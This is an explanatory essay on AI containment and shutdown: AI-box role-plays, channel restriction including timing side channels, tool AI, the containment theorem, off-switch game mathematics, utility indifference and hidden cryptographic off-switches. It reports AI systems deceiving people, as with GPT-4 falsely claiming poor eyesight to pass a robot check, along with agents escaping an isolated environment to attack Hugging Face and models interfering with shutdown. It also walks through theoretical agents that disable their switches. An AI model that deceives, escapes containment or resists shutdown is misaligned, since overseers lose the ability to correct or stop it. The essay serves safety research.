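In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a talk at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) called confining a superhuman machine "intrinsically impractical". He was answering the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who thought people could restrain such machines with rules or physical barriers and examine their results before using them. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house, with a limited data connection to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He said that over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set you free.

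At that ratio, a two-hour conversation for the masters lasts about 228 years for the prisoner, who can spend decades on a single reply. But the extra time is less useful if the prisoner knows little about the masters and can't easily test a guess about what would persuade them. The masters also control the computer, so they could run it more slowly or for only a few minutes a day. Vinge regarded speed as a weak form of superhuman intelligence, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. He expected a better kind of mind to be profoundly different from a merely faster one, though he admitted it was hard to say how.

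He also objected that rules built into the machine's mind, if strict enough to be safe, would make it clearly less capable than machines without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. This objection applies to boxes too, and it has held up better than the story about the prisoner.

### Two hours with a gatekeeper

People kept telling Yudkowsky that they would simply refuse to let an AI out. In 2002 he offered to test this by role-play, with himself as the AI and the other person as the gatekeeper. They would talk in a private text channel for at least two hours. If he was still in the box at the end, he would pay the gatekeeper a small sum.

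The rules, which Yudkowsky drew up after the second game, restrict both players. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count, and neither does getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper has to let the AI go knowingly and willingly. Gatekeepers must keep talking until the time is up, and can't consult friends or hand the decision to a committee. They may be as illogical as they like. If a gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and within the game the cure exists. Afterwards the players publish only the result.

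Nathan Russell played in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July, with $20. Both let Yudkowsky out, giving up the money. People later offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, so they had much more to lose by releasing him than Russell and McFadzean did. He played three more games on such terms. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped, saying he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

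Carl Shulman, who released Yudkowsky in the third game, said afterwards that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see the methods. He didn't think Yudkowsky could beat anyone who had a real reason outside the game to win, and he still supported boxing where it made sense. Other people have since played the game. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one defeat, and a LessWrong user who played the AI had three wins and three losses by the end of 2013.

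Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret so that nobody could read the winning argument and say it wouldn't have worked on them. The secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have found an argument for release convincing, thought that the character they were playing would release the AI, or thought that a defeat would be a useful warning to the public. These explanations have very different implications for a real box. Fraud seems unlikely, because someone who had faked his first wins probably wouldn't have then accepted expensive games and lost two of them.

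If even one gatekeeper played honestly, the games show that a person who has resolved to say no can still be persuaded to say yes. They show little else. The players weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, three wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A real gatekeeper would have far more to fear than losing a bet, but would also be under more pressure to open the box, because a real AI might have a real cure to offer.

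Security specialists would object to letting one person decide whether to release the AI. If each conversation carried an independent 1% chance of release, the chance of at least one release in 100 conversations would be about 63%. Requiring two people to agree would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 per conversation if they decided independently. But an argument that persuades one person may well persuade the other, and the AI could try to turn them against each other.

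Defenders of boxing add that an AI might not try to escape if it had a 1% chance of success and expected its owners to punish failure. Critics answer that prisoners do attempt escapes at such odds, even when the penalty is death, if staying is bad enough. Defenders reply that the owners could make staying in the box fairly good for the AI. That might work on an AI with modest wants, but it is harder to see what the owners of a paperclip maximizer could offer it.

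### Twenty answers and a million messages

An owner who is afraid of persuasion can restrict what the AI says, for example to yes-or-no answers. A series of *n* such answers can carry 2^*n* different messages, so twenty answers can carry 2^20, or 1,048,576. This is only slightly more information than four random letters of the alphabet contain, so it would be hard for the AI to persuade a gatekeeper to do anything.

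Twenty answers are still enough to pick one compound from a list of a million for chemists to test as a medicine, which could be worth a fortune. A misaligned AI could use the same twenty answers to pick a compound that passes every trial and causes harm ten years later. The narrow channel stops the AI from arguing for its choice, but also from explaining it, so the chemists have less to check.

| What the AI may send | Equivalent number of yes-or-no answers | What it could be good for |
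|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 | Saying whether a bridge design is sound |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 | Picking one compound from a million |
| 100 characters (letters and spaces) | About 475 | Naming a compound and a dose |
| A 2,000-word report | Up to about 57,000 | Explaining a design, or arguing for release |

The figures for text assume that any character can follow any other. Real English is more predictable and carries less information, but the figure in the last row is still thousands of times larger than the one in the first. Narrowing the channel reduces both the AI's influence and its usefulness, because people can't learn anything from an AI without letting it affect them.

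The owner also has to close unintended channels. Suppose the AI can choose in which second of the following minute to give each answer. The timing of each answer then conveys almost as much information as six more yes-or-no answers, so the twenty answers together convey as much as about 138. The owner can prevent this by storing the answers and releasing them at fixed times, but someone has to anticipate this channel and every other signal that the AI might control.

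Some questions are safer to ask an oracle than others because their answers are easy to check. It is hard to find the prime factors of a huge number but easy to multiply them together to check them, so an owner could safely use factors from an oracle that nobody trusted. Many mathematical proofs are similar, at least if a computer can check them. Advice on how to run a country is much harder to check, and people would probably pay more for it.

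Experiments suggest that present-day AI is less persuasive when its flow of text is limited. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes a study that compared AI systems with elite debaters. Coaching improved the debaters, but they were still 4.1 percentage points behind. When the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human typing speed, its lead disappeared. They concluded that its advantage probably came from how fast it could produce text. This is encouraging for boxing, though the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion. The study also can't show how persuasive a superintelligence would be in a short message.

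### Chalmers and the leakproof world

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered the strictest possible box. People would create AI inside a simulated world and let it grow more intelligent there, with no information passing in or out. The AI then couldn't learn anything about people that it could exploit, and it couldn't influence them. Chalmers called this a leakproof singularity, and pointed out that a perfect one would be pointless because people couldn't even look at what they had made. Looking at the AI lets information out, and asking it a question also lets information in.

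Researchers, including Aaronson, still list simulated worlds as a possible safety measure. But the way companies now build AI has made half of Chalmers's plan impossible. They train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about what people want, fear and fall for, so a model has learned a great deal about its gatekeepers before anyone puts it in a box. A developer could leave some subjects out of the training data, such as computer security or the design of the box, but a model that knew nothing about people would be little use as an adviser.

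The most thorough early study of oracles, *Thinking inside the box* (2012), came from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom at Bostrom's institute at Oxford. They examined physical barriers, limits on what an oracle could learn, and ways of shaping its goals. They recommended physical barriers in every case but thought none would be enough. They warned against naively trusting a simulated world, and found the other methods insufficient, problematic or even dangerous.

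Armstrong and colleagues still thought an oracle was a better prospect than an AI that was free to act. They considered containing an oracle and getting accurate answers from it to be simpler problems than making a free AI safe. Getting accurate answers is still difficult, because a question may not rule out answers the person asking would reject. For example, one way to reduce deaths from cancer is for more people to die of something else first. But a person at least reads an oracle's answer before anyone acts on it.

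### Karnofsky's tool AI

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky argued, in his critique of Yudkowsky's institute, that it had overlooked a simpler kind of machine. His example was Google Maps. It compares possible routes, scores them and shows the best ones, and the driver decides where to go. He thought a far more intelligent program could work in the same way:

1. It calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given the data it has.
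2. It shows the user that action, the results it expects and the main alternatives.

Karnofsky distinguished an agent, which calculates what action to take and then carries it out, from a tool, which only reports its calculation. He thought an oracle was still an agent with a purpose, so people would have to worry about its motives for saying one thing rather than another. A tool, he argued, would have no motives and so no wish to escape, which meant it wouldn't need a box. He also expected people to build powerful tools before powerful agents, since most software already worked like a tool, and thought the tools could then help make the agents safe.

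Yudkowsky replied the following month in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He complained that it was unfair to blame his institute for not having discussed tool AI, an idea that hadn't occurred to I. J. Good or Marvin Minsky and wasn't in the standard textbook. His better argument was about the second step. A driver can take in a route at a glance and knows what makes it good, but a plan to cure a disease or reform an economy would have too many consequences for anyone to read. The tool would have to pick out the ones that mattered to the user, so it would need to know what people value, which was the problem Karnofsky had hoped to avoid. Yudkowsky also thought that a program able to invent such plans would have to do original research and decide how to direct its own thinking, so it might work much less like Google Maps than its display suggested.

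This is a good reply to the claim that tools are safe, but it doesn't show that they are as dangerous as agents. If a tool leaves out an important side effect, people may still notice before they act, but an agent that makes the same mistake has already acted.

Karnofsky's forecast was partly right. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was close to a tool because it calculated which words were likely to come next and displayed them. But a language model stays a tool only as long as its users want to carry out its recommendations themselves. Programmers soon found that they could turn one into an agent with a short program that carries out each recommendation, gives the model the result and prompts it for the next step.

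### What the theorem proves

In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues published *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, which considers a containment program that would examine any AI before it ran and block it if it was going to harm people. The paper gives a mathematical proof that no such program can always be right. The proof depends on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever.

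1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect harm-checker. Given any program and its input, it always gives the correct answer to whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any harmless program T and an input for it. Write a new program that first runs T on that input and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm if T finishes, and does no harm if T runs for ever.
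4. The harm-checker's verdict on the new program would therefore tell us whether T finishes.
5. By Turing's result, no program can do that in every case, so the perfect harm-checker can't exist.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. Christian Goldbach conjectured in the eighteenth century that there is no such number, and nobody had proved or disproved this when the paper came out. A perfect harm-checker would have had to settle Goldbach's conjecture to determine whether the program in step 2 was dangerous.

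The proof is correct, but the paper's title claims much more than the proof shows. The theorem is about a checker that has to be right about every possible program. People can often prove what one particular program will do. A program that adds two numbers and stops is plainly harmless, even though no general method can sort all programs into those that stop and those that don't. In the same way, no program can always tell whether another one will delete your files, but it's still possible to prove that some programs won't.

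A checker can also be useful without being perfect. It could approve only the programs it can prove safe and reject all others, including the one about Goldbach's conjecture. It would then never approve a harmful program, but it would reject many harmless ones. This is the same trade-off as with the narrow channel, because a very strict checker might approve nothing that anyone wanted to run.

People can contain a program without predicting what it will do. If the computer that runs the Goldbach program isn't connected to anything dangerous, the program's harmful last step will fail whether or not the conjecture is true. The theorem also assumes a computer with unlimited memory, which no real computer has, though checking every state of a real computer would take far too long to be practical.

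The proof barely relies on superintelligence and applies equally to a very stupid program with one harmful instruction at the end. The theorem rules out a universal scanner that can certify every possible AI, but it leaves open whether engineers can build a box for one particular system. Pure mathematics is unlikely to settle that question. The practical difficulty with a large neural network is that researchers can't yet prove much of interest about what it will do.

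### How OpenAI's models went online

All these arguments assume that the owners want to keep the box closed. Sotala questioned this assumption in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016). He thought careful designers might contain an AI by combining outside safeguards with some motive for the AI to stay in the box. But their success may not help much if another group later releases its own AI on purpose. In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala gave several reasons why people might release an AI, including profit, competition, crime, terrorism and ethical conviction. He thought they might even put the AI in charge of a large company.

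Some safety researchers therefore see a box mainly as a way to gain time. If one careful group had the only powerful oracle for six months, it might use the answers to make everyone safer before anyone else caught up. That plan requires a long lead over competitors, and it becomes less likely to work as more groups acquire an oracle, because any of them could let its AI out.

OpenAI's first well-known experiment with giving a language model access to the web was an attempt to make it more accurate. In December 2021 Reiichiro Nakano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to answer questions using a text-only browser. It could search, follow links and quote what it found. Evaluators preferred its answers to those of its human demonstrators 56% of the time. The researchers noted that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a source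 for its own answer. WebGPT was still mostly in a box, since it could only send searches and follow existing links, and the researchers judged its risk to be very low for that reason.

ChatGPT came out a year later, and its users soon found that it knew nothing about recent events. In March 2023 OpenAI announced plugins, which let it browse the web, run code and use other companies' services, for instance to order groceries. OpenAI had released GPT-4 nine days earlier, after evaluators from Christiano's Alignment Research Center tested whether it could get a person to help it past a website's check for robots. When the hired worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. The evaluators had given the model a good deal of help, but a person had still given an AI access because of something it typed. Yudkowsky had predicted roughly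 this, on a much grander scale.

Customers' needs can quickly lead a company to give a boxed AI access to the outside world, as happened with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When OpenAI launched the cloud version on 16 May 2025, each task ran in an isolated container with no internet access. On 3 June, OpenAI let users turn internet access on. Codex was much less useful without it, because programmers often need to download other people's code or test their own against an outside service. OpenAI sensibly left access off by default and let users restrict it to websites they chose. But a very large number of users were now gatekeepers, and most of them wanted to get work done and had no reason to think they were guarding anything.

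Other products let the models do more online. Operator, released in January 2025, could click and type in its own browser. ChatGPT agent, released that July, combined a browser with a command line and could read a user's email with permission. OpenAI designed these systems to check with the user before important steps such as buying something, so a person still had some control over those steps. By 2026 the company was testing the long-running model that got around its limits on outside access.

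OpenAI opened the box in stages, for the commercial reasons that lead companies to deploy AI in general. Each stage made the product better, and a company that kept its models offline would have been selling one that couldn't look up the day's news. Yudkowsky had imagined a gatekeeper who was determined to keep the box shut and whom the AI had to persuade, but none of OpenAI's decisions required a superhuman argument from the AI. Vinge's remark about competition anticipated what happened more accurately than the role-plays did.

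Companies still rely on boxes to test what their most capable models can do. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that the company had meant to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face. The escape supports the sceptics' side of the debate, at least about the boxes that companies actually build. But a laboratory will still need a box to test whether an AI can break into computers, whatever it believes about superintelligence.

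## The proposal to rely on an off-switch

When a box fails, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, the owners can still try to turn the AI off. Alan Turing mentioned this option in a BBC radio talk in May 1951. He said that a thinking machine might be more intelligent than people. Even if people could keep it subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would feel greatly humbled as a species. He left open whether the switch would work, and the danger he described was mainly to human pride. In another talk that year, he expected machines to take control at some stage, as Butler had described in *Erewhon*. In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) interprets the talks as satire with a serious purpose, aimed above all at intellectuals who were anxious to keep their power.

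In 1960 Wiener was more worried that the person at the switch, like the owner of his imaginary bottle factory, wouldn't know in time to use it. He compared such a person to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but can't stand up because he can't feel his body's position. Wiener concluded that if people can't interrupt a machine once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

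### Fetching the coffee

Neither man explained why a machine might interfere with its own switch. Omohundro did in 2008, using the example of the robot that can't play chess while it is off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* takes the example further. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, it has a reason to stop him permanently, and nothing in a goal that mentions only chess counts against murder. But the threat of shutdown might also give people some leverage. A system that expected to be shut down might agree to have its goals changed instead, if the changed system would still do part of what it wanted.

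Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the argument its best-known form in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016). A robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its off-switch, since it can't fetch anything if it is dead. The full argument is as follows:

1. The AI has a goal that it hasn't yet achieved.
2. It can predict that shutdown would make success less likely.
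3. It has some way of preventing the shutdown.
4. Prevention would cost it less, measured by its own goal, than the shutdown would.
5. It chooses whatever it expects to serve the goal best.

If all five premises are true, the AI will prevent the shutdown, whatever its goal is. Suppose the robot values only the coffee, which is worth 1 point to it, and there is a 1% chance that someone will turn it off on the way. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 0.99 points, and disabling it is worth 1 point minus any points lost to the effort. The robot will disable the switch if it loses less than 0.01 points by doing so. When the switch is easy to disable, even a remote chance of shutdown is therefore enough reason to disable it.

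The second premise can be false even for a very clever machine. If another robot were ready to fetch the coffee, the first robot would lose almost nothing by shutting down.

### LeCun and Russell

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) that AI never had to evolve, and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate others. When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell commented that the coffee robot has no survival instinct either. He described a small decision problem in which the only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person might switch the robot off, and the robot can disable that person first. The best solution includes disabling the person, and Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

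LeCun didn't dispute the mathematics. He thought it would matter only if people who could build a superintelligent machine were foolish enough to give it an open-ended goal with no safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. He also pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. Designers could add terms to the objective if they saw bad behaviour they hadn't foreseen. As a last resort, people could build a second machine solely to stop the first, and he expected the specialised machine to win if both had similar computing power.

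Zador added that attacking people is a poor strategy for a robot because they may retaliate, and that a robot powerful enough to ignore that risk would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off-switch. Russell replied that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things researchers are trying to avoid.

LeCun's safeguard would stop the coffee robot in the example above from touching the switch if the penalty for doing so were more than 0.01 points. But the robot could also distract the person or lock the kitchen door, so the penalty would have to cover every way to avoid being switched off that the robot might find. Designers of a simple robot could perhaps list them all, but this would be much harder if the machine were better than its designers at finding them.

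The two men also disagreed about what Facebook's history showed. LeCun mentioned that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell answered that Facebook had therefore put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only a very stupid designer would do. LeCun found the story unremarkable because people had noticed the bad effects and corrected them. The story supports both of them up to a point, but Facebook's software couldn't oppose the correction. LeCun's plan to add terms later assumes that the AI will let people change its objective, which is one of the things the shutdown argument disputes.

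LeCun also asked why solitary animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate others, if goals that are only means to an end, such as survival and power, are as strong as built-in drives. The example shows that a fairly intelligent animal need not seek power, but it doesn't show that training will produce machines more like orangutans than like humans. He added that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That was a fair point in 2019, but companies now sell agents that work for long periods without supervision.

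Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that the two sides disagreed because LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of giving machines the right values, while Russell was unwilling to take the remaining risk with human survival. If Bengio was right, better evidence about AI would not have been enough to settle the argument, because they also disagreed about how much risk is acceptable.

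### The off-switch game

Russell's remedy was to make the machine unsure what people want. A robot that knows it may be wrong about their wishes can treat a person's attempt to switch it off as useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) is a mathematical analysis of this idea. Pieter Abbeel also worked at OpenAI, and Open Philanthropy helped pay for the research.

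In the game, the robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can take the action without asking, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a person to either allow it or turn the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it doesn't know how much the action is worth to her. Turning the robot off is worth 0 to her.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If the robot waits and the person never makes a mistake, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If she chooses wrongly at a rate *e*, she stops some good actions and allows some bad ones:

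Value of waiting = 0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.1 × *e* × 10 = 9 − 10*e*

This is more than 8 only if *e* is below 0.1, so the robot should defer to a person who is wrong 5% of the time, but not to one who is wrong 20%. With gains and losses of equal size, a robot that expects its action to be good should defer only if the person's error rate is lower than the probability that the action is bad. As the robot becomes more confident, it defers to fewer people. The table assumes the person is wrong 5% of the time.

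| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | Wait |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | Wait |
| 95% | 9 | 9 | Either |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | Act |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person, however confident it is. If it is completely certain what the action is worth, waiting is best only if the person is perfectly rational. They also derived a formula for the robot's incentive to wait when its beliefs follow a bell curve:

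Incentive to wait = σ²*R* − |μ|*C*

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of what the action is worth, and σ² (the variance) measures how unsure it is. *C* is the probability that the person will overrule the robot's best guess, and *R* measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its true value rises. If she presses the switch at random, *R* is zero. The robot then gains nothing by waiting and should treat her as a random hazard, like lightning, because a shutdown would give it no information about its mistakes.

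A robot is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows better than the child what it should do, so it would be irresponsible to show the child an off-switch. But an AI much cleverer than people might conclude, for the same reason, that it shouldn't defer to any of them.

A designer can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, since it would then be too uncertain to do anything useful. In the simulations, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

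Even a confident AI may defer to a person and leave its off-switch alone if it accounts for how bad a mistake could be. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the action is good, but a bad action would have a value of −1,000 instead of −10. Acting at once is then worth −0.1 on average, while waiting for the person who errs 5% of the time is worth about 8.9.

### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

Carey (2017) objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that all this depends on programmers giving the machine the right range of beliefs. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the theory behind the off-switch game. It describes a robot that serves a person while learning what she wants.) Suppose the programmers leave a cleaning robot unsure whether its owner prefers speed or quiet, but every possibility they give it treats vases as worthless. The owner reaches for the switch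 as the robot heads towards a vase. None of the possibilities the robot can consider would make switching it off sensible, so it treats her decision as a mistake and has no reason to obey.

Carey showed in several small scenarios that errors of this kind can remove the incentive to follow a shutdown command. This is a serious objection because people want an off-switch mainly for cases where the designers have made a mistake, and in these scenarios the mistake also makes the robot ignore the switch. He thought researchers should look for systems that obey under weaker assumptions, for instance if one small, carefully checked part of the program works correctly, but he found difficulties with simple ways of doing this.

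Later work makes the assumptions clearer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) grew out of a workshop in a series linked to MIRI. It covers any pattern of belief and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a robot of this kind will always shut down when it should. Among other things, the person must never ask for a shutdown that isn't needed, and the robot must know what the person has observed. Real people won't always meet these conditions, though a robot might still behave well without them.

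The off-switch game also covers only one decision, in which the person's response is the robot's only source of information about her wishes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed from those sources, and then decide for itself. Yudkowsky has called a related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Once an AI has learned everything it expects to learn about what people want, their objections give it no further reason to stop. That is harmless if it has learned correctly, and in some cases an AI that overrules a mistaken order serves people better than one that always obeys. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate over whether such behaviour is a feature or a bug. It is hard to call it a feature of an off-switch, because people need the switch most when the AI is confidently wrong.

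### Compensating an AI for shutdown

MIRI tried to make shutdown work without relying on what the AI believes about people. In "Corrigibility" (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Yudkowsky used the word for an AI's readiness to accept correction or shutdown from the people responsible for it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists three requirements that are difficult to meet at once: people can safely turn the AI off, the AI neither blocks nor forces the use of the switch, and it works effectively the rest of the time. For example, an AI that always switches itself off meets the first requirement but does no useful work.

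Armstrong had proposed a method called utility indifference in 2010. The designers give the AI a normal utility function, *U*ₙ, which scores its work, and a shutdown utility function, *U*ₛ, which gives a high score for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the AI receives *U*ₙ. If somebody presses it, the AI receives *U*ₛ plus a compensation payment. For each action *a* that the AI might take beforehand, the payment is:

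Compensation(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*]

E means the expected, or average, value. The payment is the difference between what the AI expects from working normally and what it expects from shutting down. If *p* is the chance of a press, the AI's overall expectation is:

(1 − *p*) × E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*] + *p* × (E[*U*ₛ | press, *a*] + Compensation(*a*)) = E[*U*ₙ | no press, *a*]

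The AI's expected utility no longer depends on how likely the button is to be pressed. If working normally is worth 10 to the AI and shutting down is worth 2, it receives 8 in compensation when the button is pressed, so it gets 10 either way. It gains nothing by preventing a press just to stay on, or by pressing the button just to switch off.

But an indifferent AI also has no reason to keep the button working. If the button's cable came loose and reconnecting it would take a second from the AI's work, the AI would leave it disconnected. For the same reason, it might build new machines that had no button. It also plans as if nobody will ever press the button, because the formula cancels whatever happens after a press. An AI running a furnace, for example, would do nothing in advance to make a shutdown safe.

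The formula can even reward an AI for getting itself switched off. Suppose an AI trader makes an investment that is equally likely to earn 20 or 0, and shutting down is worth 0. If nobody presses the button, the investment is worth 10 on average. Now suppose the trader can arrange for someone to press the button whenever the investment earns 0. The button then goes unpressed only when the investment earns 20, so the compensation rises to 20. The trader now scores 20 whatever happens, although the investment still earns only 10 on average.

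Soares and colleagues examined several proposals and found none that met all their requirements. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes another approach, in which the AI acts as if shutdown would never happen. Some common training methods have this effect by accident, because they evaluate each action by assuming that the AI will act in the best way from then on. Such an AI doesn't try to disable its switch, but it has no more reason than the indifferent robot to keep the switch working.

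*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises MIRI's negative results to a broad class of agents that maximise expected reward. In its setting, an agent earns nothing once it is off, for ever, while some states that people regard as catastrophic still earn a positive reward because the designers scored them wrongly. The agent can also tamper with its reward and collect more than twice the normal maximum at every later step. It therefore has no reason to choose to be off, even during a catastrophe.

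### Thornley's missing preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked which features of an agent cause the trouble. In a 2024 paper he proved three theorems about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the first theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, that its preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), that it prefers a higher chance of a better result, and that it plans by working backwards from its last decision. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

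An agent will leave the shutdown button alone only if it has no preference about whether the button is pressed, and Thornley's second theorem shows that a small change in the agent's options can create such a preference. Suppose an AI is indifferent between shutting down today after making 5 paperclips and continuing until tomorrow and making 10. If it learns that it could make 6 today, it will prefer shutting down today and try to bring about the shutdown. The third theorem shows that the more an agent cares about the distant future, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button, yet an AI needs this kind of patience to be useful on long projects.

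*Revisiting the shutdown problem* examines whether the first theorem supports the claim that difficulty in shutting AI down could be catastrophic. Many agents plausibly expect to do more good if they stay on, but the theorem applies only to agents that have a certain preference and an opportunity to act on it. How many real systems will have both depends on how developers train and use them.

Thornley proposed to prevent the preference from forming. The AI would have preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time. A person can lack a preference without being indifferent. Someone who can't choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician may still be unable to choose after the law firm offers another £100 a year. If she had been indifferent, the £100 would have decided it. Philosophers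 call such preferences incomplete.

Suppose an AI will make 5 paperclips if it shuts down after one day and 10 if it runs for two. There is a 50% chance of shutdown after the first day, but the AI could give up one paperclip to sabotage the button and cut that chance to 1%.

| | Leaves the button alone | Sabotages the button |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it runs for one day | 5 | 4 |
| Paperclips if it runs for two days | 10 | 9 |
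| Average | 7.5 | 8.95 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the options by the average number of paperclips, so it sabotages the button. Thornley's AI compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Sabotage gives it one paperclip fewer in both rows, so it leaves the button alone. It still works hard, because it prefers 10 paperclips to 9 when it runs for two days.

Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in small grid worlds to behave roughly like this, by reducing the reward when an agent keeps choosing to run for the same length of time. It is much less certain that training would give a large language model such preferences, or that they would survive further training for other purposes. Some decision theorists also object that an agent with incomplete preferences may accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off than it started. Thornley replies that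 the agent can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. A more practical problem is that the AI in the table avoids sabotage only because it would lose a paperclip, so it has no such reason to avoid sabotage when it would lose nothing.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes combining Thornley's kind of preferences with Russell's uncertainty and a scoring rule under which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. With such a rule, designers could rank obedience to a shutdown order above any number of paperclips.

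### A switch hidden in the model

While working at OpenAI, Aaronson proposed a different approach, which was to use cryptography to hide an off-switch inside an AI so that the AI could not find and disable it. The idea came from a paper by four computer scientists, including his former colleagues Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan. They had shown how someone who trains a neural network can plant a backdoor, a secret input that makes the network produce an output the trainer chose. If some standard cryptographic assumptions are true, no efficient method can tell the altered network from a normal one, even by examining every number in it.

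This was bad news for researchers who hope to make AI safe by looking inside it, but Aaronson wanted to put it to good use. Developers would plant a backdoor so that a secret input, known only to them, made the AI shut down or enter a mode in which people could control it. The AI might suspect the backdoor and might even be able to rewrite itself, but it wouldn't know what to change. It could rebuild itself from scratch, but it might then lose abilities or habits that it wanted to keep.

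Copies of the AI would inherit the backdoor too, which partly answers the usual objection that an AI will have copied itself across the internet before anyone tries to shut it down. People would still have to find the copies and get the secret input to them, which could be difficult if the AI controlled which messages it read. The people who knew the secret would also become targets for persuasion, theft or violence, and Aaronson joked about a film in which robots torture humans to find the key.

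When Aaronson described the idea in 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues had proved their result only for shallow networks, which have very few layers. He thought it was plausible but unproven for deep ones. Nobody had tested the off-switch, though he expected that researchers could try it on GPT straight away. GPT couldn't rewrite itself, so a test on it wouldn't show whether a more capable model could remove the switch. Even with a perfect hidden switch, people would still face Wiener's problem of knowing when to use it.

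### Shutdown tests and unclear instructions

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some recent models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes interfered with a shutdown and continued working. Some people took this as a sign of self-preservation, but Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought unclear instructions were a better explanation. The models had a task to finish and an instruction about shutdown, and nobody had told them which took priority. When the two researchers specified that shutdown did, the models they tested complied. Palisade replied that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it in every model.

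The unclear-instructions explanation fits most of the evidence better, because a system determined to survive wouldn't usually give up after one clarifying sentence. But this is only partly reassuring, because the coffee robot doesn't want to survive either and still resists shutdown, since it gives too much weight to its task. People who need to stop an AI in an emergency may also give hurried or contradictory orders. The tests show that developers can't assume a model will comply, but give little reason to think these models were protecting themselves for some purpose beyond the task.

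### When shutdown costs too much

Even an off-switch that works perfectly is useless if people depend on the AI too much to turn it off. The off-switch game leaves this problem out because it sets the value of turning the robot off at 0, as if people could always manage without the robot.

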